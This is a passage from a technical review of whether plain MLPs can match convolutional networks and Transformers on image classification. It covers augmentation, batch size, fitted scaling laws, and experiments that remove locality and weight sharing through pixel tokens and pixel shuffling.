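A more serious objection is that the MLP's success may not come from scale alone. Flipping and cropping the training images introduces assumptions that are partly built into a convolutional network's architecture, so augmentation may give the MLP the inductive bias that its own architecture lacks.

The results without augmentation support the objection. The six-block MLP reached only 69.9% on CIFAR-10 after pre-training on 12 million unaltered images, but 75.4% when trained from scratch with augmentation on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where pre-training without augmentation gave 15.2% and augmentation without pre-training gave 31.7%. TinyImageNet was an exception, with the pre-trained network ahead by 47.1% to 31.2%.

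Bachmann and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that augmentation teaches useful invariances as well as enlarging the dataset, and they found that the first layer's weights became localized only with augmentation. In defence of using it, they note that augmentation helps convolutional networks too, and ResNet18 was also trained with it. They add that augmentation was already known to be powerful from self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from unlabelled images, and that it provides a useful learning signal even when the labels are random.

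The first part of this reply shows that both networks received augmentation, but not that the MLP could have learned the same things from unaltered images. The point about random labels strengthens the objection, because if a network can learn something useful from augmented images with meaningless labels, some of what it learns must come from the choice of augmentations.

However, augmentation does not explain the whole improvement. With augmentation in both cases, pre-training still raised the six-block network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.4% to 91.5%. Neither extra data nor augmentation alone came close to this result.

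Nor is all augmentation knowledge about images. MixUp works one pixel at a time, so it gives equivalent results whether the pixels are in order or not. If P is a matrix that shuffles the pixels, then

P(r xᵢ + (1 − r) xⱼ) = r Pxᵢ + (1 − r) Pxⱼ

MixUp gives the network no information about which pixels are neighbours, because blending two pictures and then shuffling the pixels gives the same result as shuffling both pictures in the same way and then blending them. Only the flips and crops add spatial knowledge. The main experiments use either all three or none, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from each.

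Geiping and colleagues tried to separate the different effects of augmentation, mostly with a ResNet-18 and a CIFAR-like collection of about 200,000 images. They fitted one power law to accuracy without augmentation, f_ref, and another to accuracy with it, f_aug. The value of augmentation for a training set of x images is then

v(x) = f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(x)) − x

A distortion's value is the number of extra real images that would have raised accuracy by the same amount. With 50,000 training images, a varied mixture of distortions was worth about 100,000 more. Its value fell as the training set grew, because some of the distorted images didn't look like real ones. Horizontal flips were worth less at first but remained useful up to about 350,000 images.

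Geiping and colleagues found evidence that augmentation does more than teach invariance. They built several networks whose outputs don't change when an image is mirrored. When trained without random flips on small and medium datasets, these networks did worse than an ordinary network trained with flips, and they caught up only as the number of images grew.

In another test, the model had to recognize rotated copies of ten pictures. Random crops greatly improved accuracy, although the test set could never include a cropped picture. The researchers argue that the crops helped because the randomness of augmentation leads training to flatter minima. Sharpness-aware minimization has a similar effect without altering any images.

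So augmentation probably helped the MLP partly through ordinary regularization. Geiping and colleagues didn't test plain MLPs, though, and their comparison of architectures is hard to interpret. ConvMixer gained a lot from augmentation and the Swin Transformer gained little, a difference they attribute to ConvMixer's more general design. But Bachmann and colleagues classify ConvMixer as having a strong inductive bias, because it applies convolutions to patches.

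Training for 800 epochs without augmentation also complicates the result, because the network sees each image 800 times in exactly the same form and can memorize it. Its poor accuracy could come from this repetition as well as from the missing spatial knowledge. A cleaner test would be a single pass over about 10 billion different images, which would match the amount of training without augmentation or repeats. No public labelled collection is close to that size.

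The weaker hypothesis therefore needs a qualification, because at 12 million images scale compensated for the missing prior only when combined with augmentation, and some of that augmentation contained the same knowledge as the prior. ViTs depended much less on augmentation at this scale. Most of the ViTs that Steiner and colleagues trained briefly on ImageNet-21k did better without augmentation and regularization.

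### Larger batches and the use of MLPs in theory

Training computes each update from a batch of images, and the batch size affects which solution it finds. Small batches give noisy estimates of the gradient, and this noise often helps convolutional networks. One common explanation is that it pushes training out of sharp minima and towards flat ones. Several research groups had worked on ways to use large batches without losing accuracy.

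Bachmann and colleagues found the reverse for MLPs. They pre-trained networks on ImageNet-21k with different batch sizes, then trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 on the frozen features. Larger batches gave clearly better accuracy for every length of pre-training they tried, even though networks with smaller batches made more updates in the same number of epochs. They used batches of 16,384 images for their scaling experiments.

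Many theoretical papers study the implicit bias of SGD, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, and they often use MLPs to do so. If MLPs respond to batch size in the opposite way from convolutional networks, conclusions about gradient noise in MLPs may not apply to convolutional networks. Bachmann and colleagues say their finding calls into question the use of MLPs as stand-ins in this kind of theory, although they consider MLPs good stand-ins for studying transfer and scaling.

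But the MLPs were pre-trained with Lion, while the theory concerns SGD. Lion uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, so it moves a weight with a weak, noisy gradient just as far as one with a strong, consistent gradient. Larger batches make the signs more reliable. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* reports that Lion's advantage over AdamW grows with batch size, so the benefit of large batches may come partly from the optimizer.

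*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared five optimizers, including Lion, on language-model training and found that their ranking changed with batch size, even when each was retuned at every size. SOAP did best with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens (word fragments) but fell to third place at 2 million. These were Transformers trained on text, so the result doesn't explain what happened with the MLPs, but it does mean that an effect of batch size seen with one optimizer may not hold for another. To show that MLPs and convolutional networks really respond differently to batch size, researchers would have to train both with the same optimizer and tune it separately for each batch size.

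Bachmann and colleagues point out that large batches also suit Transformers, so the MLP may be a better model of a Transformer than of a convolutional network here. Augmentation is a more general problem for the theory, because it turned a poor classifier into a good one, yet theorists have paid little attention to it.

### Follow-up work

Bachmann and colleagues released their code and trained networks, and proposed training MLPs on far more images as the next step. As of late 2026, no one appears to have run a larger version of the experiment, so the stronger hypothesis remains untested for plain MLPs at hundreds of millions of images, the scale at which Transformers overtook ResNets.

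The most direct follow-up looked at small networks instead. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpolated-MLPs*, with Bachmann as a co-author, tried to give an MLP an adjustable amount of prior. They trained an MLP and a convolutional network side by side and wrote out the convolutions as full matrices, W_P. After each epoch, they mixed these into the MLP's own weights:

W ← (1 − α)W + αW_P

The network is a plain MLP at α = 0 and the convolutional network at α = 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.4% at α = 0 to 51.5% at α = 0.01, but was 62.1% at α = 1. Mixing in weights from an MLP-Mixer gave a similar dip.

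A small amount of convolution therefore seemed to be worse than none. But Wu and colleagues suspect that the two networks were heading for different solutions, which interfered when averaged. If so, the dip comes from the mixing method and is little evidence about the value of a weak prior. The convolutional network also did poorly, at 62.6%, so the full prior added only about 4 points in this setup. They suggested that a partial prior might be best at intermediate amounts of compute, but left larger experiments to future work.

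Other researchers asked whether dense matrices waste compute, separately from the MLP's lack of built-in knowledge about images. A block-diagonal matrix, for example, connects units only within separate groups, so a layer can be much wider for the same compute. *Compute Better Spent* (2024) found that structured matrices of this general kind could make the training error of MLPs on augmented CIFAR-10 fall faster with compute, although they contained no assumptions specific to images. *Searching for Efficient Linear Layers over a Continuous Space of Structured Matrices* (2024) argued that earlier comparisons didn't reflect large-scale training, where networks seldom see the same data twice and compute is the main limit. Under those conditions, it found several structures that matched dense matrices but none that scaled noticeably better. Dense layers may therefore explain some of the plain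 MLP's inefficiency on small image sets, but there is little sign that they would at scale.

Plain MLPs have also done well on artificial tasks with plentiful data. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) compared them with Transformers on problems such as inferring a rule from a few examples in the input. The MLPs were competitive, and did better on tasks involving relations between items. Training data for these experiments could be generated as needed. According to the paper, Transformers and other networks with stronger priors will probably dominate when data is limited.

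## How MLP accuracy grows with parameters, data and compute

The accuracy figures in *Scaling MLPs* come from a few networks trained about as far as one GPU allowed. Bachmann and colleagues also trained many smaller networks and fitted scaling laws to the results to find out how accuracy depends on scale. If those laws held at larger scales, they would predict how accurate a plain MLP could be with the budgets that Transformers and convolutional networks now get.

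### Fitting the compute law

The experiments used inverted-bottleneck MLPs in six sizes.

| Width | Parameters with 6 blocks (millions) | Parameters with 12 blocks (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 9 | 12 |
| 512 | 24 | 37 |
| 1,024 | 74 | 124 |

Bachmann and colleagues pre-trained these networks on subsets of ImageNet-21k for 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 epochs, always with augmentation. They then froze each network and trained linear classifiers on its features. The largest network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, 74.5% on CIFAR-100 and 40.7% on ImageNet, 3 to 6 points lower than with fine-tuning.

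In symbols, their measure of compute for each run is

C = FLOP(f) × 3 × N × T

for a network f trained on N images for T epochs. A plain MLP uses each weight once per image, so FLOP(f), the arithmetic for one forward pass, is about equal to the number of parameters. This count treats a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, as *Compute Better Spent* also does, while many other papers count them as two.

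The error of the best networks at each level of compute followed the law E(C) = a(b + C)^(−α) + E∞, with a different exponent α for each test. The appendix gives 0.25 for CIFAR-100. The other two exponents are 0.35, presumably for CIFAR-10, the easiest test, and 0.12, presumably for ImageNet, the hardest.

| Test | Exponent α | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 7 times |
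| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 16 times |
| ImageNet | 0.12 | 320 times |

For CIFAR-100, the appendix also reports an "intercept" of 0.16. This is apparently the irreducible error E∞, in which case no amount of compute would raise the linear readout's accuracy above 84%. The published scores are consistent with this reading. The six-block network had an error of 26.8%, or 10.8 points above E∞. The twelve-block network used 1.7 times the compute, so the law predicts an error 9.5 points above E∞, or 25.5%, which matches its published error. This is weak evidence, because the fit probably included both networks.

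Standard MLPs, without the bottlenecks and skip connections, had an exponent of 0.22 and an intercept of 0.18 on the same test. The paper gives no margins of error, so the difference between 0.22 and 0.25 may be noise.

### Why the best MLPs spend more on data

Bachmann and colleagues also fitted separate laws for runs limited by network size and runs limited by data. On CIFAR-100, the reducible error fell with an exponent of about 1 in the number of parameters and about 0.35 in the number of images. Halving that error therefore takes about twice as many parameters when size is the limit, and about 7 times as many images (2^(1/0.35)) when data is the limit.

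A common formula combines the two limits by adding them. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, trace it back to 2019:

E = E∞ + A·P^(−p) + B·N^(−n)

For a fixed number of epochs, C is proportional to P × N, so a larger network leaves compute for fewer images. Replacing N with C/P and finding the P that minimizes the error gives

P ∝ C^(n/(p+n)),  N ∝ C^(p/(p+n)),  E − E∞ ∝ C^(−pn/(p+n))

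With p = 1 and n = 0.35, the best network size grows as C^0.26, the best number of images grows as C^0.74, and the reducible error falls as C^(−0.26). The last exponent is close to the 0.25 from the direct fit to compute for CIFAR-100, so the separate fits are consistent.

Bachmann and colleagues also measured the best split between parameters and images, using only runs of 50 epochs:

P ∝ C^0.35,  N ∝ C^0.65

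With 100 times the compute, the best plain MLP would have about 5 times the parameters and train on 20 times the images. Under the equal split that Hoffmann and colleagues found for language Transformers in 2022, parameters and data would each grow 10 times. Bachmann and colleagues see the MLP's greater need for data as further evidence that its inductive bias is weak and that it needs extra examples to compensate.

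That explanation is plausible, but an unequal split can have other causes. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), a study of particle-physics models, the best split moved from balanced to strongly data-heavy, apparently because of the mix of training data. Tuning can also matter. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), also about particle physics, recovered the equal split with tuned hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and larger datasets. Bachmann and colleagues used one learning rate for all the networks in their scaling experiments.

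*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), whose theory isn't specific to images, also derives an unequal split, with the best training time growing faster than the best network size. In the MLP experiments, every run in this fit lasted 50 epochs, so more images also meant more training steps. The split therefore can't show whether the MLPs needed more distinct images or just longer training.

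The exponent of 1 for parameters may not be a general property of MLPs either. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) fitted the same kind of law to fully connected networks that estimated physical quantities. For one quantity, the parameter exponent rose from 0.22 to 0.99 as the training set grew from 224 to 114,688 examples. The exponent also depends on which parameters are counted. Counting only the weights in the blocks would lower it from 1 to about 0.75, because these weights grow 32-fold between the smallest and largest MLPs, while total parameters grow 14-fold. The total grows less because the embedding and the final layer take up most of the smallest network.

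### How small the largest run was

The largest run pre-trained the 124-million-parameter network for the full 800 epochs. It took 3.7×10¹⁸ operations by the formula above, or about 7×10¹⁸ counting multiplications and additions separately. That is about 100 hours on one GPU.

The table compares this with pre-training runs for other vision models, counting multiplications and additions separately. The figures for ResNet50 and ViT-L/16 come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues. The ViT-g/14 figure is an estimate based on the 16 billion training examples reported in *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023), assuming a billion parameters and 256 patches per image.

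| Pre-training run | Operations | Multiple of the largest MLP run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP, 12 blocks, ImageNet-21k | 7×10¹⁸ | 1 |
| ResNet50, JFT-300M | 5×10¹⁹ | 7 |
| ViT-L/16, JFT-300M, 14 epochs | 1.6×10²¹ | 210 |
| ViT-g/14, JFT-3B | 2.5×10²² | 3,300 |

Some publicly available networks were also trained with much more compute than the MLP. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) lists estimates of up to 7×10²⁰ operations for ViTs and 9×10²⁰ for ConvNeXts, about 100 times the MLP's total. These estimates seem to count only one forward pass per distinct image, so the true totals are probably several times higher. The largest NFNet took 110,000 TPU core-hours to train.

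The MLP run used little compute mainly because MLPs do so little arithmetic per image. Counting repeats, the MLP processed nearly 10 billion images, compared with 16 billion for ViT-g/14, but did about 2,000 times less arithmetic on each. The difference is large even for networks of similar size processing the same 64×64 images. An MLP with 67 million parameters needs 67 million multiply-adds per image, while ResNet-152 needs 13 billion and a ViT-B with 4×4 patches needs 23 billion.

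At equal compute, a plain MLP can process hundreds of times as many images as a convolutional network. A ResNet-50 does about 8 billion operations per image, so its original 90-epoch training on ImageNet took about 3×10¹⁸ operations. It reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, while the largest MLP reached only 43.3% with more than twice the compute and nearly ten times as many distinct images. The ResNet-50 had the advantage of higher-resolution images, with 12 times as many pixels.

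### Why the curves can't predict parity

A scaling law invites the question of when the MLP would catch up. Suppose the target is the ResNet-50's ImageNet error of 23.9%. The largest MLP had an error of 59.3% with a linear readout. With an exponent of 0.12, the extra compute it needs is

((59.3 − E∞) / (23.9 − E∞))^(1/0.12)

with E∞ in percentage points. The answer depends almost entirely on the irreducible error:

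| Assumed irreducible error | Compute needed, as a multiple of the largest run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,900 |
| 10% | 38,000 |
| 20% | 230 million |
| 23.9% or more | No amount is enough |

At the optimistic end, reaching parity would take less compute than training ViT-g/14 did. But if the split of compute between parameters and data measured on CIFAR-100 applied to ImageNet, the MLP would need about 140 times as many labelled images, or roughly 1.7 billion. Assuming no irreducible error, lowering the exponent from 0.12 to 0.10 raises the required increase in compute from 1,900-fold to about 8,800-fold. Uncertainty about the exponent is linked to uncertainty about the irreducible error, since the fitted value of the first depends on the second.

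The experiments cover too narrow a range to settle these values. The largest network has only 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the training data had at most 12 million images. Low resolution also makes the values harder to settle, since the lost detail probably raises the floor. Training on larger images might lower it but would also change the network, because the first layer grows with the number of pixels.

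A curve that fits the measured range well may not predict results outside it. *How much data do you need?* (2024) describes earlier work on vision and language models in which the exponent that best fit the observed curve could differ considerably from the one that best predicted larger runs.

Repeated epochs are another reason for caution. The compute formula counts the 800th pass over an image the same as the first, although the network usually learns less from it. Caballero and colleagues describe a 2023 formula by Muennighoff and colleagues that takes account of this by replacing the number of training examples with an effective number:

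D = U + U·r(1 − e^(−R/r))

Here U is the number of distinct examples, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and r is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. D never exceeds U(1 + r), however long training lasts. Augmentation probably makes repeats more useful by changing the images each time, but it can't add new objects or scenes.

Caballero and colleagues go further with a formula that allows the slope to change between ranges and includes a term for overfitting, which becomes important after the first epoch. They tested it on models including ViTs, Mixers and ResNets trained on subsets of JFT-300M. Across all their tasks, it predicted larger runs considerably better than the simpler formulas did. Bachmann and colleagues' law has one slope and no term for overfitting, so it would miss a change in slope or the effect of overfitting beyond the measured range.

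### Whether MLPs and convolutional networks improve at the same rate

To tell whether the architectural prior loses its value with scale, we need to compare how fast MLPs and convolutional networks improve under the same conditions. Bachmann and colleagues fitted no curve for convolutional networks. Using an exponent from another paper would not give a fair comparison, since fitted exponents depend on how researchers measure error. In *Getting ViT in Shape*, exponents changed when the test used 5 or 25 labelled images per class instead of 10.

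Exponents are also hard to compare when each curve has its own floor. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) therefore compares two kinds of image-and-text model by the slope of their curves at chosen amounts of compute. For the law used here, the slope is

dE/dC = −αa(b + C)^(−α−1)

A network with a smaller exponent can still be improving faster at a given budget if its a is large enough.

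Some theory suggests that the MLP and the convolutional network should have the same exponent. According to *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, the exponent for parameters is about 4/d when data is plentiful. Here d is the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways examples vary. If d depends only on the data, a better architecture can lower the curve but not make it steeper.

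The steeper curves that *Compute Better Spent* found with structured matrices are evidence against this, because the images and the task stayed the same. But those curves describe training error, so they don't show that structure changes how fast accuracy on new images improves.

*Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* comes closer to the missing comparison by training fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and a ViT on the same task. The test error of all three followed power laws in dataset size. But the task was to estimate physical quantities, so the result may not carry over to classifying photographs.

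### Blending a convolution into a dense layer

Another approach would be to vary the strength of the prior and measure how the best strength changes with compute. Interpolated-MLPs could be used for this because they mix an adjustable fraction of a convolutional network's weights into an MLP after every epoch, but Wu and colleagues tested them only with small compute budgets. They trained networks of 8.4 and 39.9 million parameters for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each run used between 1×10¹⁴ and 6×10¹⁴ multiply-and-add operations, at least 6,000 times fewer than the largest MLP run.

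Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of α until about α = 0.005, where it was lowest, and then rose with it. But α understates how much convolution the network receives, because the mixing happens after every epoch. If nothing else changed the weights, a fraction (1 − α)^100 of the original dense matrix would remain after 100 epochs, which is 61% at α = 0.005 and 37% at α = 0.01. The least accurate networks were therefore fairly even mixtures of an MLP and a convolutional network, which supports Wu and colleagues' suspicion that two different solutions were interfering with each other. They also trained the two networks separately and averaged their weights once at the end. The averaged network scored 48.6% on CIFAR-10, below both the MLP's 58.4% and the convolutional network's 62.6%.

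Whether the prior helped depended on augmentation. Without augmentation, all the networks overfitted, and the convolutional network and the mixtures with α = 0.5 or more did worse than the plain MLP. With random crops and flips, they did better than the MLP.

Accuracy also depended heavily on which layers contained the convolution. Wu and colleagues compared two MLPs with about 17 million parameters each, blending a convolution into 9.4 million parameters in each. Spreading the blended weights over six layers raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.4% to 60.3%. Putting them all in a wide first layer, which works directly on the pixels, raised it from 54.8% to 73.7%. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 1.7 and 16.2 points, respectively.

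## Removing locality and weight sharing one at a time, 2024 onwards

A convolutional network has both locality and weight sharing and a plain MLP has neither, so comparing their accuracy can't show which prior matters more. Comparing convolutional networks with Transformers doesn't help much, because they also differ in how they combine distant parts of an image and in how much arithmetic they do. Even Interpolated-MLPs adds or removes the two priors together. To isolate one prior, researchers have to remove it from a network without changing the rest of the design.

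In 2020, Neyshabur removed weight sharing from a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then removed locality as well. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024) theoretically separates the two priors. In the same year, Nguyen and colleagues reversed Neyshabur's order by removing locality from a Transformer while keeping weight sharing. They tested the result on ImageNet as well as on small datasets.

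### Pixels as tokens

Since a ViT's only locality comes from its patches, Nguyen and colleagues shrank the patch to a single pixel. If p is the list of a pixel's three colour values and l is its position, the network's input for that pixel is

x_l = W p_l + e_l

As in an ordinary ViT, W and all later weights are the same at every position, and the network learns the position vector e_l from a random start. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way therefore makes no difference to this network, as with a plain MLP, but unlike the MLP, the network shares weights across positions.

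The comparison networks were ViTs of the same size with 2×2 patches. The researchers shrank the ImageNet pictures to 28×28 pixels to limit computation.

| Network | Dataset | 2×2 patches (accuracy, %) | Single pixels (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | CIFAR-100 | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| ViT-S | CIFAR-100 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 75.6 | 76.9 |

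The pixel models won every comparison. They also did better at identifying flower species and at estimating depth in indoor scenes.

Shrinking a picture usually blends neighbouring pixels, which could have brought back some locality. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues copied single pixels from the original picture instead. The pixel version of ViT-B lost only 0.5 points, while the 2×2 version lost 5.2. The team also tried removing the assumption that similar brightness values mean similar things by giving each of the 256 possible values its own vector, which raised the pixel model's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.6%.

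Some knowledge of the image layout still came in through the training data. The ImageNet recipe included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and so relies on the two-dimensional grid. On CIFAR-100, the advantage of pixels over patches shrank from 2.7 points to 0.3 when ViT-S first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of the training images. After this pre-training, it scored 87.7% with pixels and 87.4% with patches.

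### The cost of extra tokens

The pixel models also used more compute. Replacing 2×2 patches with pixels quadruples the number of tokens. The layers that work on each token separately then do four times as much arithmetic, and attention, which compares every pair of tokens, does 16 times as much. In total, the pixel version needs about 5 times as much arithmetic per image for ViT-S on CIFAR-100 and 4.4 times as much for ViT-L on ImageNet.

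Pixel and patch models are closer in compute when the patch model is one size larger. On ImageNet, ViT-B with patches used about a fifth less compute than ViT-S with pixels and scored 1.6 points higher. One size up, ViT-B with pixels beat ViT-L with patches by 0.5 points but used about a quarter more compute. These comparisons don't show a clear advantage for pixels at equal compute.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect of patch size depends on whether the number of tokens or the image size stays fixed. In one experiment they kept the number of tokens at 196, so the image shrank along with the patches, from 224×224 pixels with 16×16 patches to 14×14 with single-pixel patches. Accuracy held steady at first and then fell, and the pixel model did worst. In another they kept the image at 64×64, so smaller patches meant more tokens. Every reduction in patch size helped, and the pixel model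 did best.

They conclude that ViT succeeded because of higher resolution, not because of the locality of its patches. But the patches made that resolution computationally feasible. A 224×224 image has 256 times as many pixels as 16×16 patches (50,176 versus 196), so attention over pixels compares about 65,000 times as many pairs. Locality can therefore save a great deal of compute even if it isn't needed for accuracy.

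### From 16×16 patches to 50,176 tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, treated each pixel as a token at the standard ImageNet resolution. Attention would have needed too much compute, so they used Adventurer, a network based on Mamba, which passes information along the sequence of tokens. Mamba's compute grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while attention's grows with the square of the length. They also used DeiT-B, a standard ViT, for sequences of up to 4,096 tokens and estimated the compute it would need for longer ones.

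| Patch size at 224×224 | Tokens | Adventurer-Base accuracy (%) | Adventurer GPU-hours per epoch | DeiT-B GPU-hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 196 | 82.6 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 8×8 | 784 | 83.9 | 1.76 | 1.86 |
| 4×4 | 3,136 | 84.3 | 6.86 | 9.79 |
| 2×2 | 12,544 | 84.5 | 27.45 | 80.06 |
| 1×1 | 50,176 | 84.6 | 115.08 | 967.99 |

Accuracy rose at every step, but most of the gain came from the first step. Going from 16×16 patches to single pixels removed about 11% of Adventurer's errors and took 256 times the computing time. Training DeiT-B on single pixels for the usual 300 epochs would take an estimated 290,000 GPU-hours, compared with 108 for 16×16 patches.

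The gains were much larger at lower resolution. On 64×64 images, DeiT-B improved from 68.2% with 16×16 patches to 81.3% with single pixels. A 64×64 image has only 16 tokens when split into 16×16 patches.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the longer sequence alone could explain the improvement. They kept the 16×16 patches and lengthened the sequence by interpolating between tokens, which added computation but no new information. On 128×128 images, lengthening DeiT-B's sequence from 64 to 1,024 tokens this way raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while reaching the same length with smaller patches raised it by 4.2 points. This suggests that the extra tokens help mainly because they contain new information.

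They attribute the gain to information that larger patches lose through compression, but this can't be the whole explanation. A 16×16 colour patch contains 768 values and a DeiT-B token has 768 numbers, so the first layer doesn't have to discard anything. Accuracy also kept rising below 8×8, where a token has far more numbers than the patch has values. A likelier reason is that smaller patches let the network process and compare smaller parts of the image separately.

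The result is weaker evidence against locality than it first appears, because higher resolution with large patches worked better. With the same number of tokens and similar compute, Adventurer-Base scored 0.4 points higher with 16×16 patches on 448×448 images than with 8×8 patches on 224×224 images. The higher-resolution version, at about 84.3%, also matched the 4×4 version, which has four times as many tokens. This advantage ends at the resolution of the original photographs, which average about 490×430 pixels. Past that point, only smaller patches can provide more detail.

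Satellite images reach this limit sooner. *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (Ligensa, Pauls and colleagues, 2026) tests networks that estimate tree height from images whose pixels each cover 10×10 metres, so neighbouring pixels can show quite different things. Pixel-level Transformers generally beat those with larger patches. But the task requires a separate estimate for every pixel, which favours small patches more than classification does.

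Ligensa and colleagues also tested cheaper forms of attention. In ordinary attention, softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V, the matrix QKᵀ has an entry for every pair of tokens. One alternative, called efficient attention, changes the order of the multiplications:

softmax(Q) (softmax(K)ᵀ V)

The size of the product in the brackets doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so computation grows only linearly with that number. The result approximates ordinary attention, because applying softmax to Q and K separately is not the same as applying it to their product.

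### Shuffling pixels before cutting patches

Another way to remove locality is to shuffle the pixels and then cut the image into patches as usual. This adds no compute, because the network still processes 196 tokens of 256 pixels each, but each token's pixels now come from all over the image.

The shuffle has to be the same for every image, because separate shuffles make it impossible to learn what each position means. A shared shuffle preserves all the information in the images. In *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalization measures, a ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 handwritten digits had an error of 2.2% on the original digits, 6.0% with one shared shuffle and 46.0% when every digit had its own shuffle. Changing the order of whole patches during training is also harmful. In *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025), a Transformer-XL reached at most 39.1% accuracy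 on ImageNet when the patch order changed with every batch, about 15 points below its result with the worst fixed order.

Nguyen and colleagues trained ViT-B on ImageNet after swapping random pairs of pixels, using the same swaps for all images.

| Swaps | Share of pixels moved (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 82.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 82.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 81.9 |
| 10,000 | 39.9 | 80.5 |
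| 20,000 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| 25,000 | 99.6 | 57.6 |

Most of the damage came at the end. After 20,000 swaps, about 10,000 pixels were still in place, as many as in a 100×100 image, and the network may have relied on them. After 25,000 swaps, fewer than 200 were left. Swapping distant pixels did more harm than swapping close ones.

Neither the fully shuffled ViT nor the pixel model has useful locality, yet shuffling lowered accuracy by 25 points while using pixel tokens did not reduce it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that shuffling also breaks weight sharing. In an ordinary image, weights that detect a vertical edge in one patch can detect one in any other patch. After the shuffle, each token contains a different arrangement of scattered pixels, so no single set of weights can detect the same pattern in all of them. Pixel tokens avoid this problem because they all have the same three colour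 channels. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that removing both priors is "not yet feasible".

The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the shuffled ViT still shares its weights. The sharing no longer fits the images, which may be worse than not sharing at all. A direct test would give every pixel its own weights, but for a ViT-S on 32×32 images that would increase the number of weights from 22 million to about 22 billion.

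Neyshabur's results seem to conflict with those from the pixel Transformer. In his shallow network, removing locality reduced accuracy far more than removing weight sharing did. But he removed locality from a network that had already lost weight sharing, while the pixel Transformer lost locality and kept weight sharing. The experiments suggest that a network can do well with either prior alone but does much worse with neither. This reading is tentative because the networks differed in many other ways and Neyshabur used only small images.

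### Which networks a shuffle affects

Tolstikhin and colleagues had run a similar test in 2021 with much more data. They trained Mixer-B/16 and a ResNet-50 on shuffled versions of JFT-300M, then fitted linear classifiers using five ImageNet images per class. Reordering the patches and applying the same pixel shuffle within every patch did not change Mixer's accuracy, but considerably reduced the ResNet's. Shuffling pixels across the whole image cost Mixer about 45% of its accuracy and the ResNet about 75%. Training on 300 million images therefore did not make up for the mismatch between the ResNet's prior and the shuffled data.

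The same pattern appears in smaller experiments. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022) reports that a ViT with 2×2 patches did as well on shuffled CIFAR-100 images as on the originals when the shuffle left its patches intact, while two convolutional networks did much worse. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), a CNN reached 99.5% accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits but did worse on shuffled ones. An MLP did almost equally well on both and beat the CNN on the shuffled digits throughout training.

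*Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) made the broadest comparison on ImageNet. Its network, also called the Perceiver, takes all 50,176 pixels as separate inputs. To reduce computation, it passes information from the pixels into a few hundred learned vectors and does most of its processing on those vectors alone.

| Network | Original ImageNet (%) | Shuffled ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
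| ResNet-50 | 73.5 | 39.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.7 | 61.7 |
| Perceiver, built-in position features | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Perceiver, learned positions | 70.9 | 70.9 |

The Perceiver's 78.0% depends partly on built-in knowledge of the image layout. Except in the last row, Jaegle and colleagues attached features describing each pixel's two-dimensional position before they shuffled the image, so every pixel kept its original position information. When the Perceiver had to learn the positions instead, its accuracy was 7.1 points lower, though shuffling still did not affect it.

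Shuffling wouldn't lower a plain MLP's accuracy either, but that doesn't make it a good classifier. The best plain MLP that Bachmann and colleagues trained scored 43.3% on ordinary ImageNet pictures without averaging over crops. The ViT scored 57.6% on almost completely shuffled ones, after training on about a tenth as many distinct images. The 14-point gap shows that locality and weight sharing are not the only differences that matter between these networks. It doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the ViT also had higher-resolution images and far more compute.

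### Predicting the next pixel

Pixel-level networks can also learn from images without labels, by predicting each pixel from the ones before it. In 2020, Chen, Radford and colleagues, in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, did this with Image GPT, which used almost the same architecture as the language model GPT-2. It treats an image as a sequence of pixels x₁, x₂, …, x_n, row by row, and learns the probability

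p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1})

To shorten the sequence, the researchers replaced each pixel's three colour values with one of 512 colours. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to features from the middle of the network. These features worked better than those from the last layer. On 32×32 ImageNet images, accuracy rose from 41.9% with 76 million parameters to 60.3% with 1.4 billion. A version with 6.8 billion parameters, trained on 64×64 images that included 100 million from the web, reached 72.0% when the classifier used features from five layers. The best unsupervised convolutional network in the comparison scored 76.5%.

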